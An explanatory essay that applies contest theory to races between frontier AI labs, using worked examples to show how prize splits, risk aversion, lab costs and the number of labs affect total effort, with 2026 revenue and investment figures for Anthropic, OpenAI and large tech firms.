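# Winner-take-all prizes, risk aversion and effort in races between AI labs

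## What a contest is, and why AI labs are modelled as being in one

Contest theory is the part of economics that studies competitions where participants spend something to win and cannot get it back if they lose. Economists have applied it to lobbying, lawsuits, promotions at work, sport, war and patent races. Some researchers have applied it to AI labs, meaning any team or company that develops frontier AI. A lab that trains a very large model and comes second has still paid for the chips and the researchers, while the lab that comes first may collect most of the reward.

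Liu and Treich (2021), in *Optimality of Winner-Take-All Contests*, report the usual finding that an organiser with a fixed budget draws the most total effort from competitors by giving all of it to the winner. They add that economists have typically reached this result by assuming that competitors are indifferent to risk, and that real contests often pay several prizes. If the result holds for AI labs, splitting the gains from advanced AI among several labs, instead of letting one take everything, would slow the race, but if it does not hold, splitting them could speed the race up.

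### Effort, prizes and equilibrium

A contest is a competition in which participants expend effort they cannot get back, win or lose, to increase their chance of winning a prize or their share of it. An ordinary auction is not a contest, because the losing bidders keep their money. Konrad, in *Strategy and Dynamics in Contests*, counts patent races as contests, since a firm cannot recover its research spending when a rival gets the patent.

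Modelling AI labs as being in a contest requires a prize worth racing for. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built an early model of an AI race on the assumption that the first true AI will be very powerful and transformative. They offer the model for any technology where reaching the goal first brings a large advantage. If the second lab could copy the first within weeks and sell at the same price, there would be much less to race for.

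Effort, written x, is the money, compute and staff a lab puts into getting ahead. Total effort is the sum of x over all the labs. Safety work that doesn't help a lab win isn't counted in x, even though it comes out of the same budget.

The prize pot, written V, is the total the contest pays out to all labs. In a winner-take-all contest, one lab gets the whole pot. The prize gap is what the winner gets minus what a loser gets. With two labs and a pot of 100, winner-take-all means a gap of 100, while a split of 70 and 30 leaves a gap of 40. Under the second split, each lab receives at least 30, so only 40 depends on the result. Lazear and Rosen (1979), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, found that when workers compete for a promotion and care only about their average earnings, the gap between the prizes determines how much they invest in winning, and the level of the prizes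 affects only whether they enter.

In *The theory of contests*, Corchón allows the value of the pot, V, to grow with the competitors' efforts. Something similar could well be true of AI, since more research may produce a more valuable technology. Holding V fixed is still the natural starting point, because any change in effort must then come from how the pot is divided.

How much a lab should spend depends on how much its rival spends, and the rival has the same problem. Economists look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of efforts from which no lab can gain by changing its own effort alone. Suppose two labs compete for a prize of 100 that goes entirely to the winner, and each lab's chance of winning equals its share of total effort. If both spend 10, each has an even chance of winning and gains 50 − 10 = 40 on average. This is not an equilibrium, because a lab that raises its spending to 20 while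 the other stays at 10 wins two times in three, and its average gain rises to about 67 − 20 = 47. If both spend 25, each gains 25 on average. A lab that goes up to 30 gains about 24.5, and a lab that drops to 20 gains about 24.4, so neither has a reason to change. The equilibrium is 25 each, although both labs would be better off at 10 each.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reach an equilibrium in small steps, each cutting its safety precautions a little in response to the others' last cut, so no team has to calculate the equilibrium in advance.

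### How effort turns into winning

The rule that connects the labs' efforts to their chances is called a contest success function. The literature relies on a handful of them.

In a lottery contest, also called a Tullock contest after the economist Gordon Tullock, a lab's chance of winning is its share of total effort. A lab that spends 30 against a rival's 10 wins three times in four. The smaller spender still has a real chance, which seems right for research, where luck matters.

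In an all-pay auction, the lab that puts in the most effort is certain to win, and the losers don't get their effort back. An effort of 30 beats 29 as surely as it beats 10, so a tiny lead can win the whole prize. In a rank-order tournament, the best performer wins, but performance depends on luck as well as effort, so the lab that puts in the most effort can lose.

A shared-prize contest divides the prize in proportion to effort, with no element of luck. If two labs spend 30 and 10, they receive 75 and 25 out of a prize of 100. Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2020), in *Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests*, point out that the lottery contest uses the same formula. In a lottery contest, the result is each lab's chance of winning the whole prize rather than its share.

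In a patent race, effort raises the rate at which success arrives. In Loury's (1979) *Market structure and innovation*, each firm invests a sum that determines how soon it can expect to finish, but the actual date is random, and the first firm to finish wins the prize. Suppose one lab would succeed after three years on average and its rival after six, with each lab's rate of success constant over time. The first lab then wins two times in three, as it would in a lottery contest if it spent twice as much as its rival. Unlike the lottery contest, the patent race also describes how long the labs take to succeed. Here, the first success by either lab comes after two years on average. If both labs double their effort, and this doubles both rates of success, their odds of winning stay the same and the average wait falls to one year.

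Most of the theory uses the lottery rule or a close relative, partly because it is easy to solve. A better justification is that, as Corchón notes, other economists have derived rules of this family from models of innovation tournaments and patent races. He also reports a proof by Stergios Skaperdas that rules of this family follow from a short list of plausible conditions, including that more effort always raises a contestant's chance of winning and that these chances depend only on the efforts, not on who makes them.

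Corchón disputes one condition on that list, that the relative odds of the remaining contestants stay the same when one drops out. He constructs a three-team league in which two of the teams are equally likely to finish top, but one of them would be certain to win if the third team stayed away. Something similar could happen among AI labs if, say, one lab quit and all its staff joined the same competitor. The lottery rule is a reasonable approximation, but it deserves less trust when the number of labs changes.

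### Attitudes to risk

If the prize is worth 100, a lab that outspends its only rival three to one has a 75% chance of winning all of it in a lottery contest, but receives 75 for certain in a shared-prize contest. The lab's attitude to risk determines whether it prefers one to the other.

A risk-neutral lab cares only about the average payoff, so it has no preference between 50 for sure and a coin toss for 100 or nothing. A risk-averse lab prefers the sure 50, and would accept somewhat less than 50 to avoid the toss.

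Economists show this on a graph with wealth on the horizontal axis and utility, which measures how much the lab values that wealth, on the vertical axis. For a risk-neutral lab, the graph is a straight line because each extra unit of wealth adds the same utility. For a risk-averse lab, it is concave, meaning that it rises but keeps flattening. If utility is the square root of wealth, for example, 100 gives a utility of 10 and nothing gives 0, so the coin toss averages 5. A sure 50 gives about 7.1. A sure 25 gives 5, so this lab would swap the toss for any sure sum above 25.

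A prudent lab would rather face an extra risk when it is well off than when it is badly off. Suppose a lab is equally likely to end the year with 100 or 40, and must also accept a coin toss that adds or subtracts 30. It can choose whether the toss happens in a good year or a bad one. Choosing the good year means it could end with 130, 70 or 40, while choosing the bad year means it could end with 100, 70 or 10. Both choices have the same average, 70, and the same variance, the standard measure of spread. The prudent lab chooses the good year because it then cannot end with 10.

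On the graph, the utility curve of a lab that is both risk-averse and prudent bends sharply at the left, where the lab is poor, and straightens towards the right. Its slope, called marginal utility, drops quickly at first and then more and more slowly. This means that marginal utility is convex and the third derivative of utility is positive. Prudence matters in contests because the loser also bears the cost of its effort, and without the prize it is poorest, so each dollar spent reduces its utility most.

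Liu and Treich cite experiments in which people tend to be both risk-averse and prudent. Those findings are about individuals, and a company with outside investors may behave differently.

Economists often use a utility function with constant absolute risk aversion, −exp(−r × wealth), because it makes calculations convenient. The number r measures how strong the aversion is. At r = 0.01, the coin toss for 100 or nothing is worth as much as a certain payment of about 38, and at r = 0.02, about 28. These figures are the same for a poor lab and a rich one because wealth doesn't affect how a lab with this utility ranks gambles, which is not very realistic. March and Sahm use this form in *Contests as Selection Mechanisms*, and it builds in prudence as well as risk aversion.

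March and Sahm describe two opposing effects of risk aversion on effort. A lab expends effort whether or not it wins the prize, which gives a risk-averse lab a reason to hold back. But effort also lowers the chance of losing, so a lab that dreads losing has a reason to spend more.

Labs may face two kinds of uncertainty besides who will win. A risky prize is one whose value the labs don't know when they choose their effort. For example, they might expect a prize of 100 that turns out to be worth 50 or 150. Hidden progress means advances or successes that rivals cannot observe during the race. A lab that has heard nothing from its competitor cannot tell whether the competitor is stuck or nearly done.

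### More effort, less waste or less danger

A division of the prize that raises total effort can be good or bad, depending on what the effort does. Different branches of contest theory developed around different views of this.

The sponsor of a contest usually wants more effort. In *Entry into winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests*, Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2010) note that governments and philanthropic donors widely use contests to encourage work on technologies they care about. Employers have a similar aim. Lazear and Rosen (1981) used their tournament model to explain why a vice-president's salary may triple on the day of promotion to president, even though the person's skills have not. The large salary is a prize that motivates everyone further down the company. Lazear and Rosen also found that too large a gap between prizes makes workers invest too much, and that a competing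 firm can lure them away with a smaller gap.

The literature on lobbying, by contrast, treats effort as waste to be reduced. Corchón traces it to papers by Tullock in 1967 and 1980 and by Anne Krueger in 1974 on rent-seeking, which is spending to capture wealth without creating any. If two companies each spend 25 on lobbyists to win a monopoly worth 100, their spending doesn't make the monopoly more valuable, and society loses resources worth 50. Corchón remarks that a planner concerned with social welfare would stop many contests of this kind, yet might subsidise contests in research and development. Patent races of the sort Loury modelled fall in between, because the losers may duplicate the winner's work but the public gets an invention.

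AI adds a third goal, which is to reduce danger. Effort on capability brings the result sooner. In the patent-race example, if both labs double their effort, they halve the average wait and leave their odds against each other unchanged. A shorter wait would be the whole benefit of a race for a new medicine, but in a race to build a system that the labs do not yet know how to control, it also cuts the time they have to learn. Effort on capability may also crowd out safety work. Armstrong and colleagues modelled this second danger, with teams that can get ahead by skimping on precautions.

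Changes that make a race less wasteful often make it less dangerous too, but not always. If a lab moves a tenth of its budget from capability to safety, its total spending stays the same, but someone worried about an accident would see a large improvement. If every lab saves money by dropping its safety team, the race becomes less wasteful in terms of total spending but more dangerous.

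## Describing an AI race: the prize, the labs' aims and who pays for losing

How a different division of the prize would change the labs' effort depends on how much second place is worth, how many labs are competing, what each lab is trying to maximise, how hard the technical problem is, and who loses money if a lab fails. These facts affect the size of the change and can reverse its direction.

### What a lab is trying to maximise

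Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, built a model of an AI race that makes most of these assumptions easy to see. The prize is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle every kind of problem humans can. The first lab to build it gains a definitive advantage over the others. A lab's chance of winning is

a·x / (b + x + rival effort)

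where x is the lab's own effort. The number a, between 0 and 1, is the highest chance the lab could ever reach with its technology and skills. The number b stands for technical difficulty. If b were zero, a lab without rivals could reach its highest chance by spending almost nothing. If a is 1 and b is 0 for every lab, the formula is the same as in a lottery contest, where somebody always wins. Otherwise, it is possible that nobody builds AGI, however much the labs spend.

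Suppose the prize is worth 1, a is 0.5, b is 20, each unit of effort costs 0.005, and no rival is active. Naudé and Dimitri assume that a lab wants the highest chance of winning it can get without expecting to lose money. If the lab puts in x units of effort, its average winnings are 0.5x/(20 + x) and its costs are 0.005x. These are equal when 20 + x = 100, so the lab puts in 80 units, which gives it a 40% chance of winning and an average profit of zero. In general, it puts in a/c − b units, where c is the cost of a unit of effort.

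A lab that maximises profit stops much earlier. Each extra unit of effort raises its chance of winning by less than the one before, and it stops when the next unit would add only 0.005 to its average winnings. This happens when (20 + x)² = 2,000, or at an effort of about 24.7. Its chance of winning is then about 28% and its average profit about 0.15. The other lab has the same technology, costs and prize but spends more than three times as much.

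### Whether only the best-placed lab competes

Naudé and Dimitri conclude that only the lab with the highest a/c − b will enter the race. Suppose a rival has the same a and c but finds the problem harder, with b at 30. It would spend 70 units of effort if it were alone. Once the better-placed lab spends 80, the rival's first unit costs 0.005 but adds only about 0.0045 to its average winnings. Later units add even less, so the rival cannot break even and stays out. If the two labs were equal, any division of the 80 units between them would be an equilibrium, including 40 each.

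This result depends on the labs' aims. Naudé and Dimitri themselves show that a weaker lab may enter when the stronger one maximises profit, because the stronger one then leaves some room. The same numbers give these equilibria:

| What the labs maximise | Better-placed lab spends | Rival spends | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both maximise their chance of winning | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Better-placed lab maximises profit, rival its chance of winning | 9 | 61 | 70 |
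| Both maximise profit | 23.3 | 19.7 | 43 |

When only the better-placed lab cares about profit, the weaker lab spends almost seven times as much. When both care about profit, they spend similar amounts, and their total effort is about half of what a single lab would spend if it maximised its chance of winning.

Several labs are racing. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic in front in June, ahead of OpenAI and of SpaceX, which owns the AI lab xAI, and noted that Google planned to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out. The labs may be racing because they disagree about who is best placed, so the race doesn't prove that they maximise profit. A lab that overestimates its own a will enter a race that it should avoid under the model.

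Naudé and Dimitri expected the number of serious competitors to stay small, at perhaps half a dozen. They cited US patent applications in machine learning, which Amazon, IBM and Google dominated at the time. Their estimate has held up better than the patent evidence for it, since Anthropic, now one of the serious competitors, did not exist in 2018.

Outsiders cannot easily tell what a lab maximises. After Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as necessary over training and releasing models to be confident that they were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he wrote, in a message that Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reproduces. A lab that kept this promise would be maximising neither its profit nor its chance of winning. Such a promise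 is easy to make, but Anthropic's founders have the power to keep it against shareholders' wishes. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows Customers Paying Over $1M A Year* (2026), Anthropic's proposed share structure gives 50.1% of the votes to a company owned by the seven founders.

### Adding a second prize or splitting the first

Naudé and Dimitri also consider a lab that fails to build AGI but ends up with an advanced AI that is still worth something, which they call akin to a second prize. Suppose this AI is worth 0.2 and the lab's chance of getting it is 0.4x/(20 + x). The second prize adds 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 to the value of trying, so the lab behaves as if a had risen from 0.5 to 0.58. It breaks even at 0.58/0.005 − 20 = 96 instead of 80, and a profit maximiser would spend about 28.2 instead of 24.7.

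The example is a little conservative, because Naudé and Dimitri assume that the lesser result is at least as easy to reach as AGI. If the highest chance of reaching the lesser result were 0.5 rather than 0.4, the lab would spend 100.

They overstate how much the extra effort raises the lab's chance of winning the top prize, though. Their formula puts that chance at 48% in this example, but 0.48 is the lab's average winnings from both prizes. Its chance of building AGI is 0.5 × 96/116, or about 41%. The lab spends a fifth more than before, but its chance of the top prize rises by only about one percentage point.

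The extra effort in Naudé and Dimitri's result comes from a larger total prize, not from dividing the gains from AI among several labs. The top prize in the example is still worth 1, and the extra 0.2 is added to it. If the 0.2 came out of the top prize, leaving 0.8, the lab would spend 76, which is less than the 80 it spends for a single prize. Even if the lesser result were as easy to reach as AGI, the lab would spend 80 with this split, the same as before. The result is consistent with the usual finding that a single prize draws the most effort, because that finding is about dividing a fixed total.

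A larger pot doesn't always increase effort. In the earlier lottery contest between two labs for a prize of 100, each spent 25. If a government adds 20 for whichever lab loses, the pot grows to 120, but the gap between winning and losing falls to 80, and each lab spends only 20. Naudé and Dimitri's second prize increases effort because a lab has to work for it, and both labs can win it. The effect of a second prize in AI therefore depends on where the money comes from and what a lab must do to get it.

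Naudé and Dimitri suggest that governments could offer such prizes by buying advanced but non-dominant AI systems. They argue that this would make labs invest more in good research and might reduce the number that could afford to compete. Their model doesn't show that the research would be safer, because x doesn't distinguish effort on safety from effort on capability. In their 2018 abstract, they claimed that a second prize would improve the quality of research but also raise the probability of AGI, which would make public control more urgent. The abstract of the journal version, *The race for an artificial general intelligence* (Naudé and Dimitri, 2019), leaves out the claim about quality but keeps the rest.

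Another of their proposals, a tax on AI, would instead reduce effort. If a government took 20% of the prize in the original example, the lab that maximises its chance of winning would cut its effort from 80 to 60, and the profit maximiser from 24.7 to 20.

### How long a lead lasts

In Naudé and Dimitri's account, the winner gains a lasting advantage, but so far leads in AI have been short. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests of AI models into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In July 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had led the index for longer than any other model. Its lead lasted about a year, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, and the next longest, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4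 in February 2024. Between then and July 2026, the lead changed 17 times, and the median model kept it for about seven weeks.

These figures count models rather than labs, so they include cases where a lab beat its own record. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, counts 12 times since GPT-4 that the record passed from one lab to another. The two counts may cover different periods, but labs seem to have overtaken each other often. The index also covers only models that Epoch could test, and a lab may have a better unreleased model.

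A winner's profits also depend on how quickly cheap imitations appear. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, which makes it difficult to charge much for a closed model that is only slightly better. In May 2026 Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson reported on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch AI compares the gap of 8 points on the index to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. It noted in its June newsletter that the lag had grown slightly since October 2025.

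The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared results on public tests with results on private ones, which developers cannot easily prepare for, and found that the gap was almost twice as large on the private tests. If the same correction applied to Epoch's figure, the lag would be closer to eight months. But customers don't always need the best model. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged in August that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and other tasks that Anthropic had made its money from.

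### What the runner-up earns

In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and OpenAI had $10 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). By this measure the race was far from winner-take-all, since the runner-up had 59 cents of revenue for every dollar the leader had.

AI companies prefer to quote annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's at more than $65 billion in August. OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, according to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. These figures are less reliable than quarterly revenue. OpenAI's figure adds subscription income to recent usage projected over a year, so a good month can raise it a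 lot.

According to the same report, the stall was largely due to the poor reception of OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2. OpenAI's sales had surged after it launched GPT-6 in September. A lab's income seems to depend heavily on how good its newest model is, so the runner-up has a strong reason to keep spending.

The value of second place is revenue minus the cost of serving customers. OpenAI's operating loss for the quarter was $10.9 billion by the figures that PYMNTS reports. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) gives the Financial Times' figure of about $13.5 billion, which includes pay in shares. Anthropic's operating loss was $567 million. OpenAI's loss includes the cost of developing new models, which in the language of contests is effort, so it doesn't show that second place is worth less than nothing.

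Investors' valuations are another guide to what second place is worth, though reports of them differ. In early December OpenAI was trying to complete a funding round that valued it at $1.25 trillion. Dina, citing the Financial Times, says that Anthropic was trading at $1.4 trillion, while the Wall Street Journal reported at nearly the same time that its shares were 45% above their listing price, which would make it worth about $2.2 trillion. OpenAI was therefore worth between 57% and 89% as much as Anthropic. One investor in both companies told the Financial Times that they "do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another". Even the correct ratio would overstate the value of permanent second place, because investors in the runner-up are also paying for the chance that it will overtake the leader.

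### Who carries the losses

OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to a report by The Information cited by Dina and by CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). A July OpenAI presentation, also cited by Dina, put the total for 2026 to 2030 at $278 billion. OpenAI said it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, but it has agreed to buy about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. Investors are paying for most of its part in the race. If OpenAI failed, they could lose everything they had put in but no more, and its suppliers would hold contracts that it could not honour.

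Anthropic loses far less on its operations, but it too relies on outside money. It raised $81.3 billion when it went public, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports another $26 billion from a private sale of shares to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, and nearly $900 billion in commitments to buy computing. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but Asianet Newsable explains that $72.4 billion of this was an accounting charge. Anthropic had issued notes that holders could convert into its shares, and the charge reflects the rise in the notes' value as the company became more valuable, not money spent on getting ahead.

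Suppliers share the risk in other ways. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, an analysis of company filings, describes a company that borrowed about $35 billion to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. The chipmaker Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of that debt. If Anthropic stopped paying the lease, Broadcom could lose more than many of Anthropic's shareholders.

The largest sums come from companies with profitable businesses. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up what four of them expected, as of 30 October, to invest in 2026: $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Google, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta. The total is $720–740 billion, up from about $640 billion in their January plans. Most of the money has come from the companies' own businesses, but they have little left over. A Turkish report, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar!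 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026), found that the four invested $496.7 billion in the first nine months of the year, while their operations brought in $498 billion. Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, bought back none of their own shares in those months, after spending over $66 billion on buybacks in the same months of 2025. The companies are also borrowing more. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that these four and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026.

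These investments are a poor measure of effort in the contest sense. Much of the money pays for data centres that serve ordinary cloud customers. Adding the investments to the labs' own spending would also count some money twice, because when Anthropic rents computers from Google, the same machines appear in Google's investment and in Anthropic's costs. And in a contest model, losers can't get their effort back, whereas a company that drops out of the AI race still owns its data centres and can rent them to the winner. Researchers' salaries and the cost of training a model that nobody ends up using fit the contest model much better.

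### One lasting winner or several

The evidence on leads and revenue suggests a race with several lasting competitors. The leader changes often, the runner-up has substantial sales, and open models follow the leading ones within months. Large companies also own parts of their rivals. Google builds its own models but also owns shares in Anthropic, which would gain value if Anthropic won. This narrows the gap between winning and losing for Google.

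The case for a single winner depends mostly on what AI might do later. Naudé and Dimitri cite Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that the first AGI could prevent any other from emerging. Less dramatically, a lab could use its best model to build the next one faster, so that a small lead grows instead of disappearing. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its increasing use of AI in research may cause its models to improve faster than its safety work, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). If the leading lab gets most of this acceleration, the seventeen past changes of lead are a poor guide to whether the lead will change again.

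Access to funding could have a similar effect. Anthropic's revenue lead helped it raise record sums, while OpenAI cut the size and target valuation of its latest funding round. Dina notes that OpenAI has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive. A runner-up that pays more for capital has a higher unit cost, c, which reduces its effort in Naudé and Dimitri's model. If c rises from 0.005 to 0.006 in the original example, the lab spends about 63 instead of 80.

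For now, the commercial race looks more like one with a valuable second prize than like winner-take-all. A company in that race may also be in the race to AGI, which may still be winner-take-all. A lab that expects it to be will care more about being first than about this year's revenue.

### What the spending can and cannot say about risk

These enormous sums don't prove that the labs like taking risks, or even that they don't mind it. In Naudé and Dimitri's example, a lab that maximises its chance of winning a prize worth 1 spends 80. A profit maximiser would also spend 80 if it thought the prize was worth 5. Both are risk-neutral, and an observer who saw only the spending could not tell them apart. A risk-averse lab might also spend heavily if it dreaded losing enough, and so might a lab that gambles with other people's money.

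How a company arranges its finances may be more revealing. Amodei told CNBC that Anthropic hoped to earn an investment-grade credit rating and borrow at some point, according to The Korea Times. Rating agencies give good ratings to companies that seem likely to repay their debts, so a company that wants one has a reason to avoid reckless bets. OpenAI's $130 billion would cover about three years of losses at the rate it expects. A prudent lab would keep a reserve like this, but so would a lab that planned to spend it all. Google's stake in Anthropic protects Google if its own models lose, though Google may also have thought the shares were a good investment.

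The people who run a lab may also feel differently about risk from the people who fund it. An investor who owns shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic has little reason to worry about which one wins, and may want each to act as if it were risk-neutral. Anthropic's seven founders have much more of their wealth in one company. The Korea Times puts their combined stake at about 10%, worth nearly $150 billion at the listing price. They would bear only a tenth of any fall in the company's value, but that would still be a huge personal loss. No published figure shows whether this makes them more cautious, or whether they are so rich that losing a few billion dollars matters little to them.

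## Total effort when labs are indifferent to risk

We assume here that every lab is risk-neutral and wants the highest average profit it can get. Real labs may want something else, but this assumption lets us calculate exactly how much each lab would spend and how that changes when the prize is split.

### The lottery contest, step by step

Take n equal labs in a lottery contest for a pot V, all of which goes to the winner. A unit of effort costs one unit of money. If one lab spends x while its rivals together spend R, its average profit is

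V·x / (x + R) − x

One more unit of effort adds V·R / (x + R)² to the lab's average winnings and 1 to its costs. The gain shrinks as x grows, so the lab should keep adding effort until the gain equals 1, at (x + R)² = V·R.

Since the labs are equal, look for an equilibrium in which they all spend the same amount. Then R is (n − 1)x and x + R is nx, so the condition becomes n²x² = V(n − 1)x. Dividing both sides by n²x gives each lab's effort:

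x = V(n − 1) / n²

Total effort is n times this, or V(n − 1)/n. With a pot of 100, the results are:

| Number of labs | Each lab spends | Total effort | Average profit per lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

When another lab joins, the existing labs each spend a little less, but the newcomer spends more than they cut, so total effort rises. Each additional lab raises it by less, with a third lab adding 16.7 and a tenth only 1.1. If two of three labs merged, and the merged lab was no better than the remaining one, total effort would fall by a quarter.

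Adding labs can lower total effort, depending on how luck is distributed. *The shape of luck and competition in winner-take-all tournaments* studies rank-order tournaments in which performance is effort plus luck. When the cost of effort rises with the square of effort, total effort grows with the number of players if luck follows a normal distribution, but shrinks if it follows a Pareto distribution, in which extreme values are much more common. Extra effort helps a lab only when it could change who comes first. With many labs and Pareto luck, the luckiest lab is probably too far ahead for a little more effort by any other lab to matter. If the race to AGI depends on a rare breakthrough, the table above could be wrong about the effect of adding a lab.

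### When the highest effort always wins

In an all-pay auction, no predictable level of effort can be an equilibrium. If two labs both spend 40, either can win for certain by spending 41. If one spends 100, the other should spend nothing, but then the first lab has spent far more than it needed to.

The labs have to choose their effort unpredictably. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and a lab's only rival picks its effort at random, with every amount between 0 and 100 equally likely. A lab that spends x then wins with probability x/100, so its average winnings are x, the same as its spending. Every effort from 0 to 100 therefore gives an average profit of zero, and the lab is willing to randomise in the same way. Each lab then spends 50 on average, so their total effort averages 100, the full value of the prize.

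With more labs, each still makes no profit on average in equilibrium, so together they spend the whole pot on average. Three labs spend an average of 33.3 each, and five spend 20 each. Each lab spends less as the number of labs grows, as in the lottery contest, but the total stays the same.

Two labs therefore put in twice as much effort when the lab with the most effort always wins as they do in a lottery. Cases in between can be modelled by raising each lab's effort to a power τ before working out its share of the total. The lottery contest has τ = 1, and *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) notes that the contest approaches an all-pay auction as τ grows without limit. For two equal labs, the same steps as before give an effort of τV/4 each, as long as τ is no more than 2. Their total effort is 75 at τ = 1.5 and already equals the pot at τ = 2.

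*From Monopoly to Competition* also suggests that contest organisers could raise τ by using technology to observe effort better. Good public tests of AI models might have a similar effect, because if customers can tell which model is best, luck and marketing matter less and each lab has more reason to spend.

### Splitting a fixed pot

In 1902 the statistician Francis Galton asked how an organiser should divide £100 between first and second prizes, and proposed a ratio of three to one. As Moldovanu and Sela (2000) point out in *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests*, Galton never said what the organiser was trying to achieve, so his answer is somewhat arbitrary.

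With two labs in a lottery contest, the effect of a split is easy to calculate. Suppose the winner gets 80 and the loser 20. A lab gets at least 20 whatever it does, so its average profit is

20 + 60·x / (x + R) − x

The guaranteed 20 doesn't change what an extra unit of effort is worth. The labs behave as they would in a winner-take-all contest for 60, so each spends 15 instead of 25, and total effort falls from 50 to 30.

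In general, the total effort of two labs in a lottery contest is half the gap between the prizes. Moving one unit of money from the winner to the loser narrows the gap by two and lowers total effort by one. In an all-pay auction between two labs, total effort equals the whole gap on average, so the same 80–20 split reduces average total effort from 100 to 60. Moldovanu and Sela also observe that only the difference between the prizes matters to two contestants, so a single prize always draws the most effort from them. An organiser who wanted the least effort would promise each lab 50 regardless of the result, and neither would spend anything.

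A shared-prize contest also gives each of two equal labs 50 in equilibrium, but it doesn't reduce their effort. A risk-neutral lab values a guaranteed share of the prize as highly as the same chance of winning all of it. The profit formula is therefore the same as in the lottery contest, and each lab still spends 25. (The risk-averse competitors that Liu and Treich study would not value the two equally.) Sharing the gains from AI slows risk-neutral labs only if part of a lab's share doesn't depend on its effort. If the labs divided half the prize equally in advance and the other half in proportion to effort, each would spend 12.5.

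With three labs, a second prize gives a lab something to work for even if it can't come first. Suppose a lottery awards a first prize of 80, and a second lottery between the two losers, based on the same efforts, awards 20. Each lab then spends 18.9, for a total of 56.7, compared with 66.7 for a single prize of 100. Moving 20 from the first prize to the second therefore reduces total effort by 10, half the reduction with two labs.

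### Labs with different costs

So far, effort and spending have been the same thing. When labs have different costs, effort means the amount of useful work a lab does, such as computing, and spending is what it pays for that work.

Suppose two labs compete for a prize of 100 in a lottery contest, and effort costs one lab 1 per unit and the other 2. Each lab adds effort until another unit would raise its average winnings by no more than the unit costs. The low-cost lab therefore puts in 22.2 units and the high-cost lab 11.1. Total effort is 33.3, compared with 50 if both labs had a cost of 1. Each lab spends 22.2, but the low-cost lab wins two times in three.

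Total effort fell in this example because effort became more expensive on average, not because one lab had an advantage. In a lottery contest between two labs with costs c₁ and c₂, total effort is V / (c₁ + c₂), so two equal labs with a cost of 1.5 would also put in 33.3 units in total. If one lab's cost were ⅔ and the other's 1⅓, the average would still be 1 and total effort would be 50, but the labs' combined spending would fall from 50 to 44.4.

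In an all-pay auction, unequal costs reduce total effort even when the average cost is the same. If the labs' costs per unit are 1 and 2, the high-cost lab never puts in more than 50 units, because any more would cost it more than the prize is worth. In equilibrium it puts in nothing half the time and averages 12.5 units, while the low-cost lab averages 25. Their total averages 37.5 units, compared with 66.7 for two labs that each have a cost of 1.5.

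In some widely used models of static contests, where everyone chooses their effort once, differences between contestants can either raise or lower total effort. Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, found no robust theoretical basis in static contests for economists' frequent claim that such differences discourage effort. This finding does not cover races in which labs learn partway through that they have fallen behind.

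A weak lab may also have no effect on total effort. If two labs with a cost of 1 per unit are each putting in 25 units, the first unit from a third lab would add just under 2 to that lab's average winnings. If its cost is 2 per unit, it stays out, and the other two still put in 25 units each. In the table for n labs, n should therefore count only the labs that would find it worthwhile to compete.

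### When labs don't know each other's ability

Moldovanu and Sela consider a contest among three or more risk-neutral contestants who know their own ability but not their rivals'. Each contestant's cost parameter is drawn independently from the same known distribution, and a lower parameter means higher ability. The contest is an all-pay auction, except that the second-highest effort may also win a prize.

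Whether one prize or several draws the most effort depends on marginal cost, the cost of one more unit of effort. Marginal costs rise if a lab first hires the best available researchers and then has to pay as much for less productive ones. They fall if the first unit requires an expensive data centre that makes later units cheap. The version published in 2001 reports that a single prize draws the most effort when marginal costs are constant or falling, but that several prizes may do better when marginal costs rise.

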